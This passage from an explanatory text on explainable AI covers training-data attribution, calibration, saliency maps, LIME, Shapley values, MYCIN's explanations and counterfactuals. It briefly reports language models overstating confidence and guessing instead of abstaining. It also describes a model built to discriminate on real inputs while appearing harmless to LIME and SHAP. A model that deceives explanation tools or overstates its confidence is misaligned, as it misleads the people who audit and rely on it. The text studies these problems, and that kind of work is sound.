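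XPLAIN also had limits. Swartout rebuilt only parts of the advisor, and the system could not explain the requirement that had exposed the myxedema mistake. It also did not handle questions about what terms meant. In informal trials of the old advisor in 1979, one user did not know how to answer the program's question about whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because the function was abnormal but not changing. Swartout, who was sitting in, had to explain the question.

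The larger difficulty is that a person has to write the domain model and the principles. Neural networks are trained without anyone writing these, so their training leaves no comparable record of reasons.

### Tracing a decision to training examples

What training does leave is the data. Training-data attribution tries to find which examples in that data are responsible for a given output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. An exact answer would require retraining the model once for every example, so they estimate it with a formula from statistics:

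I(z, t) = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a training example, and t is the case whose prediction needs explaining.
- g(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on z. The loss is a number for how wrong the model is, and the gradient lists how quickly it would rise if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. g(t) is the same for t.
- ᵀ turns the list g(t) on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
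- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss over all the training examples curves around the trained parameters. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- I(z, t) is the influence of z on t, meaning the rate at which the loss on t changes as z receives slightly more weight in training. A negative value means that z helps with t.

In other words, g(z) is the direction in which z pushes the parameters, H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the other examples resist, and g(t) converts the resulting movement into a change in the loss on t. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n. (Some later papers drop the minus sign from the formula, so that positive scores mark helpful examples.)

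Suppose a model predicts the same waiting time for everybody, and its loss is half the squared error. It learned from 100 recorded waits with an average of 5 minutes, so it predicts 5. One recorded wait was 9 minutes, and a new customer waits 8 minutes. The gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 for the recorded wait and 5 − 8 = −3 for the new one, and H is 1. The influence is −(−3)(−4) = −12, so by the formula, removing the 9-minute wait should raise the loss on the new customer by 12/100 = 0.12. Actually removing it lowers the average to about 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.122.

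Koh and Liang made the same comparison on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. For the 500 images that most influenced the result for one misclassified digit, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also found that a training image's influence on a result differs from its resemblance to the image being classified. Some pictures of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

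The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. The Hessian is also far too large to compute for a big model. With one billion parameters, it would be a table of a billion times a billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

Even exact calculations would leave another problem. If a thousand web pages state that Paris is the capital of France, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page would have an influence near zero even though the model learned the fact from them together.

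### What attribution finds in language models

Researchers have nevertheless applied influence functions to very large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers models with up to 52 billion parameters. It analyzes the models before they are fine-tuned into assistants, so it shows which texts made an answer available to the model but not why the finished assistant chose it. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reach 70 billion parameters by compressing the stored gradients. Their training sets contain up to 3.8 million examples, which is still tiny compared with the text on which a large language model first trains.

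It is harder to tell whether the results are right. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two kinds of test. One checks whether the scores predict what happens when researchers retrain the model on random parts of the data, and the other checks whether the scores rank known supporting examples first. A method could pass one test and fail the other, because a text can support an answer without having caused it.

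In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in small GPT-2-style models. For each fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every training sentence they could find that named both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on the rest. This let them identify the facts that only the first model had learned and check whether influence functions pointed to sentences containing both names.

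Even with the best of three methods, at most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both, and only 26 percent did when the training text was Wikipedia. A closer look at one method on the Wikipedia model found that 66 percent of the top sentences named only one of the two, such as a sentence that mentions Paris but not France for the fact that Paris is in France. Results were better for some grammatical patterns, reaching as high as 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars".

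Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. In the paper's counts, the second models still got more than half of the facts the first models learned, so a fact need not come from sentences that state it. For example, a model might pick up that Paris is a common answer to questions about France. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, but they report similar trouble at larger scale. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in 2025 and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues, also in 2025, found that ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact.

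People also want to use attribution to change a model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tried this with abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage or discourage abstention most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more reliably, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

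So the scores pick out examples that matter, but the effect they predict often doesn't appear. This may be partly because the formula describes a tiny change in an example's weight, while deleting the example is a large change. For someone who asks a language model where it learned something, a list of influential texts is a reasonable lead but weak evidence that any particular text was the source.

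### Teaching a general distinction

All of these methods start from a single decision, but a person who wants to know what an agent has learned may find a teaching explanation more useful, such as an account of how two classes differ. Sheh and Monteath think such explanations help people judge whether a system will handle new cases.

Teaching usually involves simplifying. MYCIN had a rule that distinguished kinds of meningitis by the amount of protein in spinal fluid, with five ranges and several numbers for each. An expert summarised it for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus, and one above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. XPLAIN could produce a similar simplification from its own records. In an earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout has the system translate the general principle about dangerous effects instead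 of the separate instructions for calcium and potassium, which gives a shorter and clearer account of what the advisor does.

A simplification can also be false. "The device reports exercise when your body is warm" is correct for 200 of the detector's 250 possible combinations of readings. All 50 errors occur at a pace above 3, so it is a good explanation for a wearer who never runs. Swartout calls such deliberate simplifications "white lies" and suggests that a system could take them from its earlier versions. The digitalis advisor once reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, and later by an amount that depended on how low the potassium was. A user could learn the threshold version first. This seems fine as long as the system corrects the simplification before anybody relies on it.

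### Prior cases and retrieved documents

An agent can also explain itself with knowledge from outside its model. The detector might tell its wearer that she had nearly the same readings on Tuesday, when she confirmed that she was lifting weights. This is an example of case-based reasoning, which finds similar past cases and reuses what people learned from them.

Cases similar to the one being decided are easy to confuse with cases that influenced the model's decision. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) compares the two. Similar cases take little computation to find and have done well in user studies, but they may have played no part in the decision. Influence methods try to find the examples that affected the decision, but they take a lot of computation, often return unusual examples, and tend to return many of the same examples for different decisions.

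Weber and colleagues argue that a model's data rarely contains everything a person needs to hear, and that experts should supply the rest. To test this, they invented 54 loan applications and wrote 15 explanations, such as that an applicant was accepted despite having no job because her credit score was excellent. A program then chose among the explanations based on similar applications. It chose correctly about 54 percent of the time using the application and the decision, and 66 percent of the time with extra features the researchers had designed. This only weakly supports their argument, because the extra features recombined facts already in the loan data.

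A language model can use outside knowledge when the system searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and shows them to the user along with the answer. The user can read a passage and see whether it supports the answer, which is a big advantage over tracing the answer to training data. However, a supporting passage does not show that the model relied on it. A model asked for the capital of France would probably answer "Paris" whatever it retrieved. To test whether the model relied on a passage, someone can delete or alter it and ask again. This takes one more query, whereas the same test on a training example requires training the model again.

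### Calibration and stated confidence

People may want to know how likely an answer is to be right, as well as where it came from. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated system gives answers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them are correct.

Suppose an agent gives ten answers at 90 percent confidence and six are correct. A calibrated agent would average nine, so this one is overconfident by 30 percentage points on these answers. The sample is small, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each answer had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, six or fewer would be correct only about 1.3 percent of the time. Eight correct answers would be only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated agent gets eight or fewer about 26 percent of the time.

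Researchers often summarise calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If the same agent gave ten more answers at 60 percent confidence and six were correct, that group would have no gap, and the average over all 20 answers would be 15 points. A low average doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. An agent that gave 60 percent for all 20 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 12 were correct, but its scores wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

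A number next to an answer isn't always a probability. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules attached 0.4 to *E. coli*, which a doctor could easily read as a 40 percent chance. Clancey notes that the numbers in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed likelihood with judgments about costs and benefits.

A language model's confidence in an answer can mean the probability it assigns internally or the figure it writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models' internal probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found the same for GPT-4 before the training that made it an assistant, and noticeably worse calibration afterwards.

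Stated confidence has been less reliable. Wei and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models to answer short factual questions and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage (*Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*). Answers with higher percentages were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. These models are now several generations old, so the degree of overstatement may have changed. A user can still take a stated 90 percent as a sign that the model is surer of that answer than of one at 60 percent, without taking either number literally.

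### Where the knowledge ends

Sometimes a system should give no answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, includes this as its "knowledge limits" principle. Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The paper gives the example of a program that identifies birds. If the program is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it finds no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that it cannot tell the species.

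The second half of the principle depends on calibration. If four in ten of an agent's 90-percent answers are wrong, a rule that it answer only when it is at least 80 percent confident won't prevent those errors. The first half is difficult because the readings may not show that anything is wrong. In the sauna, the detector's readings are all within their normal ranges and look just like those of somebody lifting weights, so no check on them would catch the problem. Someone who knows the reason behind the rule, that the device treats warmth as a sign of exertion, might catch it, because they can think of other things that make people warm.

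Language models often answer when they should decline. Luo and colleagues cite large evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which models were poor at declining to answer many kinds of unanswerable question, and fine-tuning could make them worse at it.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something close to this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer, and calls this the hallucination rate. The rate varies widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort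 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates give a model's wrong guesses as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. They don't measure calibration, because they don't compare stated confidence with results. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 10, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 10 of the other 50. The first model's rate is 60 percent and the second's is 20 percent, but the second gives more wrong answers, 10 compared with 6. Someone choosing between them would need to know how often each is correct as well as how often it guesses.

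## Explaining how the agent read its input

The exercise detector measures its wearer correctly in the sauna, but its conclusion is still wrong. Someone who asks how an agent read its input might therefore want to know what the agent received, how it interpreted that input, or which parts of the input affected the output.

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a goat "sheep". The software crops the photograph and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, and the crop may have cut off the horns. People can check this by looking at the image the classifier received. If the horns are still there, the error happened during classification. The classifier may have misidentified the horns as branches, or it may have recognised them but given more weight to the grassy hillside. A list of the parts of the image that affected the output could reveal the second error.

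The detector received a temperature of 8, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2. It interpreted these readings to mean that the wearer was warm and moving slowly, and its rules then used pace and temperature to conclude "exercising". A loose sensor would corrupt the readings themselves, while the sauna only affects how the detector interprets them.

Most research in this area concerns which parts of the input affected the output. Feature attribution methods assign each part a number for its effect, and differ in how they calculate it.

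### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel matters to a classifier. The simplest kind uses gradients:

1. Run the image through the network and take its score for one label, such as "sheep".
2. Work backwards through the network to find how quickly that score would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Show the pixels with the largest values, usually ignoring their sign, as the brightest.

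Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass, but it only measures the effect of tiny changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a score of 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the score is 0.993, all of it due to x, but the gradient is only 0.034, so x looks unimportant. The detector is a more extreme case. If its sensors could report fractions, raising the temperature from 8 to 8.1 would not change its output, and neither would a similar change in heart rate or pace, so all three gradients are zero.

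Researchers have proposed many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation produces crisper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM stops at one of the network's last layers and produces a coarse patch of colour. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. In the example above, a reference of x = 0 gives x the full 0.993.

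### LIME

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
3. Record the classifier's score for each copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. Its coefficients are the attributions.

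*GLIME* (2023) writes the last step as a choice of coefficients w that minimises

E[π(z) (f(x_z) − w·z)²] + λ‖w‖²

Here z is a list with a one for each visible patch and a zero for each greyed-out patch, x_z is the altered image, f is the classifier's score, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and E is the average over random choices of z. The last term, with strength λ, discourages large coefficients.

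People can read a linear model easily, but it may not describe the classifier accurately. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the case being explained.

The result also depends on which readings count as close to the actual ones. Suppose someone explains the detector's report by fitting a linear model to its reports for all readings within 1 of the actual ones. All of these reports are "exercising", so every coefficient is zero. Within 2, the device reports "not exercising" only when pace is 4 and heart rate is 1. Heart rate therefore gets a positive coefficient, pace a negative one and temperature zero, although temperature is what the device tested. Temperature gets a nonzero coefficient only when the range widens to 3, which includes a temperature of 5.

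Random sampling also makes LIME less stable. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 patches and 1,000 altered copies. There are more than a quadrillion ways to grey out some of 50 patches, so a second run will use different copies and may rank the patches differently. Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME's stability at 1 out of 5, compared with 4 for SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. Making more copies would reduce this variation, but somebody would still have to decide which copies count as close to the original.

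Pictures full of grey patches are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so its scores for them may reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can exploit this weakness by training a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, which makes the explanations look harmless.

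### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- d is the number of inputs.
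- S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is how many it contains. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known.
- ! is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i if the inputs are revealed in random order. The second bracket is how much the average output changes when someone who already knows the inputs in S also learns i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i makes over all possible orders.

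We can apply this to the detector by counting "exercising" as 1 and "not exercising" as 0, and assuming that the three readings are independent and that each sensor's values are equally likely.

| Readings known | Average output | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 |
| Temperature 8 | 0.92 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 |
| Heart rate 2 | 0.70 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 |
| Pace 2 | 0.50 | Half of temperatures are above 5 |
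| Temperature and heart rate | 1 | "Exercising" at any pace |
| Temperature and pace | 1 | Heart rate not used |
| Heart rate and pace | 0.50 | Half of temperatures are above 5 |
| All three | 1 | The actual report |

In the first three calculations, 0.4 is the probability of a pace above 3, and 0.6 is the probability of a pace of 3 or below. The number after each is the probability of "exercising" at that pace, given what is known.

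Three inputs can be revealed in six orders. This table shows how much the average changes when each reading is revealed:

| Order | Temperature | Heart rate | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, heart rate, pace | +0.30 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Temperature, pace, heart rate | +0.30 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Heart rate, temperature, pace | +0.30 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Heart rate, pace, temperature | +0.50 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
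| Pace, temperature, heart rate | +0.50 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Pace, heart rate, temperature | +0.50 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Average | +0.40 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

The three averages add up to 0.38, which is the difference between the average output of 0.62 and the actual output of 1.

Heart rate gets +0.04 even though the detector never used it. All of this credit comes from the three orders in which heart rate comes before pace. At that point the pace could still be above 3, in which case the report would depend on heart rate, and a heart rate of 2 would make it "exercising". The credit therefore reflects how heart rate would have affected the report at paces other than the wearer's actual one.

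The score for pace is misleading in a different way. The device checked pace first, and the pace of 2 sent it to the temperature rule. But pace gets −0.06, because the device reports "exercising" less often for slow wearers than for fast ones. With this wearer's temperature and heart rate, the device reports "exercising" at every pace, but the negative score might lead her to conclude that her slow pace counted against the report and that moving faster would have made it more secure.

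The numbers correctly show how each reading moves the output away from the average, but they don't explain well how the detector reached that output. The sentence "exercising, because pace is at most 3 and temperature is above 5" better explains what the device did.

The Shapley value does have a strong mathematical justification. It is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions:

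- The contributions add up to the total.
- Interchangeable inputs get equal credit.
- An input that never changes the average, whatever else is known, gets zero.
- If two models' outputs are added together, so are the contributions.

Heart rate does change the average in some cases, so giving it credit is consistent with the third condition.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every subset of inputs, which means 8 values for three inputs and more than a million for 20. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It is a version of LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it tried every subset. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact Shapley values quickly.

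### Choosing what to compare with

The +0.04 for heart rate depends on treating all combinations of readings as equally likely, including a fast pace with a heart rate of 1. If nobody in the reference data had that combination, and fast movers' heart rates were spread evenly from 2 to 5 with nothing else changed, the average output would rise to 0.70. Filling in missing readings from people picked at random in that data would then give temperature +0.40, pace −0.10 and heart rate exactly 0.

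It could instead fill in the unknown readings only from people who match on the known ones. Heart rate then gets a credit of about +0.01, because a heart rate of 2 is slightly more common among fast movers in this data. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour picking people at random because matching confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer matching for managing risk, because random filling can test a model on combinations that never occur. For someone asking what a model does with its inputs, random filling seems better, since matching can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

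Comparing with a single reference case can change the answer much more. Suppose the reference case is a woman resting on a sofa, with a temperature of 3, a heart rate of 1 and a pace of 1. The device reports "not exercising" for her. Compared with her, the wearer's temperature gets all the credit (+1) and the other two readings get none. If the reference case is instead a man on a bus, his temperature and heart rate might be the same as hers but his pace might be 4, because the sensor picks up the bus's movement. The device reports "not exercising" for him too, but compared with him, the wearer's temperature and heart rate get +0.5 each and pace gets 0.

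The same problem arises with images. If the reference for Integrated Gradients is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, however much it matters. If a classifier recognised a black sheep by its colour, the map would still score the black wool at zero. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference from zero to the average input could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

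In their taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey describe each attribution method by five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the reference the input is compared with, the path from that reference to the actual input, which altered inputs to try, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. In one comparison they cite, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods made the same choices, because otherwise they measure different things. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices and any test results.

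This is a good reply to the complaint that attributions depend on the reference, since the sofa and bus answers are both correct. But someone given an explanation usually sees one set of numbers and no checklist. A company could also pick whichever reference gives the most convenient result. And stating the choices doesn't help if a method's output barely depends on the model.

### Scrambling the model

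In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

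Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the entire network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original signs. Viewers who saw only the brightness of each pixel could easily miss the change in signs.

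Later work found similar problems in other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that pass the output score back through the network and divide it among the units at each layer. For one variant, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after scrambling the last three layers. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested maps from a crop disease detector, using only 40 images. SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the next block was randomized too. The correlation fell to 0.32 or below only when earlier layers were also randomized. For Grad-CAM maps, randomizing the final layer alone lowered the correlation to 0.39.

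In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question what these tests measure. They point out that pure noise passes easily, because two random maps don't resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the sky in a photograph, the layers above them can't either, so the sky should be dark in the maps made before and after randomization. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients in a different test, which measured how much the prediction changed when parts of the image were blurred.

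*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers an explanation for completely random networks, which the argument about lower layers does not cover. Many test images contain a single object. A map for a trained network should highlight that object, but an untrained network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld therefore put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

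A more recent reply is that the calculation can change without the map showing it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which credit flows back through a network, and finds that they change as soon as the top layer is randomized, even where the maps stay similar. This may help researchers, but someone who sees only the map still can't tell that the calculation has changed.

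The replies show that these tests are a bad way to rank methods, and that a method that fails on one set of images may still be useful on others. But the replies are little help to a person looking at an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle. If that object is a sheep, a map that outlines it is weak evidence that the classifier used the sheep, because some methods would outline it for an untrained network too. A map that highlights the hillside and leaves the sheep dark would be more informative.

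### Naming an input and saying how it was used

Even a faithful attribution leaves out how the model used the inputs. Suppose one bank lends only to people who have both a job and savings, and another lends to anyone who has either. An applicant with both gets a loan from each bank. If the baseline is an applicant with neither, her job and her savings each get a Shapley value of 0.5 at both banks. But if she had no job, the first bank would refuse her and the second would still lend. The attributions are identical, so she can't tell from them which rule a bank uses.

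Sheh and Monteath think this distinction accounts for much of the disagreement about whether neural networks are explainable. Researchers who only expect an explanation to name the inputs that mattered can reasonably say that a saliency map explains a network, but those who expect to learn how the network used those inputs will disagree. Sheh and Monteath consider information about the boundaries between decisions enough to show how a model used its inputs, even if that information comes from outside the model.

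### Explanations in human concepts

It is also hard to tell from a saliency map what the agent took the input to be. If the map highlights the goat's head, the classifier may have responded to the horns, the shape of the face or the colour of the fur. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that locate the important regions of an image from those that use semantic concepts, such as "horns".

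One well-known method of the second kind is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a classifier uses horns to recognise goats, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures that show horns and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Find the direction in that layer's activity that best separates the two sets.
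4. Take many pictures of goats and check how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for "goat".

If the score rises for nearly all the goats, and much more often than it does for directions found from random pictures, the classifier is probably sensitive to horns. This result concerns goats in general, so it is closer to a global explanation than a saliency map is. It also depends on the pictures used to find the direction. If all the horned animals in them were standing on rocks, the direction might represent rocks. The method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

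In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a list of named concepts, such as "horns: yes" and "wool: no", and another part uses only that list to choose the label. A person can read the list, correct a wrong entry and see whether the label changes. However, people usually have to label the training images with the concepts as well as the answers. The concept names can also mislead, because the score for "horns" may include information about the background.

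The choice of concepts matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose a detector listed "warm" and "moving slowly" before reporting "exercising". In the sauna, both concepts would be accurate, and the wearer would have to notice for herself that warmth is a poor sign of exercise there. If the detector listed "exerting herself" instead, she could see the mistake and correct it.

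## Explaining a decision: why, why not, what if and how to

Someone who accepts how an agent interpreted its input may still want to know how it then reached its decision. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could answer such questions. It asked the doctor for facts about a patient and applied its rules to the answers. Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY or HOW to get an explanation.

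### Up and down MYCIN's reasoning

These commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe first added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule MYCIN was working on, written in the programming language LISP. Once the team could translate rules into English, doctors could read them too. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

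Both commands used a record of the consultation called the history tree. Each node in the tree contained a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried for that goal. If a rule needed a fact MYCIN did not have, finding that fact became a new goal one level down. WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it.

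*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, was gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and could grow with or without oxygen. Under one of its rules, these facts would be strong evidence that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN moved up a level, explaining that it needed the category to identify the organism.

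The doctor then used HOW to ask how MYCIN had established two of the facts. MYCIN had used another rule, which it cited by number, to conclude that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. It had recorded the organism as gram-negative because the doctor had said so in answer to an earlier question. A doctor can use a trace that goes back this far to find a mistake in her own answers.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. It looked up every rule that could have led to it and reported why each had not applied. In one example, a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. Only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule required a round organism, but this one was rod-shaped.

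The exercise detector never asks its wearer for anything, so when she asks why it reported "exercising", her question corresponds to MYCIN's HOW.

### Four algorithms for a decision tree

The study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that the detector comes from gives an algorithm for each of four questions about a decision tree, and compares the resulting explanations in an experiment with users. The detector's two rules form a small tree with four paths:

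- Pace at most 3 and temperature above 5: "exercising"
- Pace at most 3 and temperature at most 5: "not exercising"
- Pace above 3 and heart rate above 1: "exercising"
- Pace above 3 and heart rate of 1: "not exercising"

The actual readings are a temperature of 8, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2.

| Question | What the algorithm does | Answer for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Follows the path that the readings took | Pace is at most 3 and temperature is above 5 |
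| Why Not | Finds the closest path to the other result and reports where the two differ | Temperature is above 5, and would have to be 5 or below |
| What If | Reruns the tree with readings that the person chooses | With a pace of 4, still "exercising" |
| How To | Searches for readings that give the result the person wants, keeping fixed any that she names | With pace and heart rate fixed, temperature at most 5 |

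For Why Not, the algorithm has to choose between two paths to "not exercising". One begins with the same pace test as the actual path and differs only on temperature. The other differs at the pace test and also requires a lower heart rate, so the first path is closer to the actual one.

What If gives a definite answer, but the wearer has to think of the right readings to try. She could change a single reading in 17 ways, and only five of these, the temperatures from 1 to 5, would change the report.

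How To does this search for her and lets her exclude changes she can't make. If she is in a sauna and can't cool down, she can fix the temperature at 8 instead, and the algorithm returns a pace above 3 with a heart rate of 1. If she fixes both temperature and heart rate, the algorithm finds no solution, because the device then reports "exercising" at every pace.

### Searching for a counterfactual

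A neural network has no decision path that a person could read. A system can still answer What If questions just by running the network on a new input, but to answer Why Not and How To questions, it has to search for an input that gives a different output.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose an influential version of this search. Their counterfactual explanations state that a model gave a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have given a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. To find it, they solve

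min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the actual input, and x′ is the altered input that the search is looking for.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input.
- y′ is the output that the person wants.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, which measures how much has changed.
- λ sets how heavily missing the desired output counts compared with distance.

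If λ is very low, the optimal solution changes almost nothing and misses the target. The search therefore solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′. Each round adjusts the data and keeps the model's parameters fixed, the reverse of training. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

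Searches of this kind usually follow gradients, so they would not work on the detector, whose gradients are all zero. There are only 250 possible combinations of readings, so a program could try them all. For larger problems, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a method called CFNOW, which first finds any input that changes the decision and then refines it. CFNOW can handle tables, images and text.

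A counterfactual makes a stronger claim than a trace. Under one of MYCIN's rules, a gram-negative, round organism is probably *Neisseria*. As Wachter and colleagues point out, MYCIN might still have concluded *Neisseria* if the organism had had another shape, because the rule doesn't exclude that result. A counterfactual is a claim that the result would have been different, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once. But it reveals very little about how the model works. A bank's model might weigh 20 facts about an applicant, and she would learn only that an extra $10,000 of income would have changed the decision.

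### What counts as a small change

The wearer's readings could change in two ways to give "not exercising". Her temperature could fall from 8 to 5, or her pace could rise from 2 to 4 while her heart rate fell from 2 to 1. Which change is smaller depends on how we measure distance:

| Measure of distance | Temperature to 5 | Pace to 4 and heart rate to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
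| Each change divided by its sensor's range | 3/9 = 0.33 | 2/4 + 1/4 = 0.75 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

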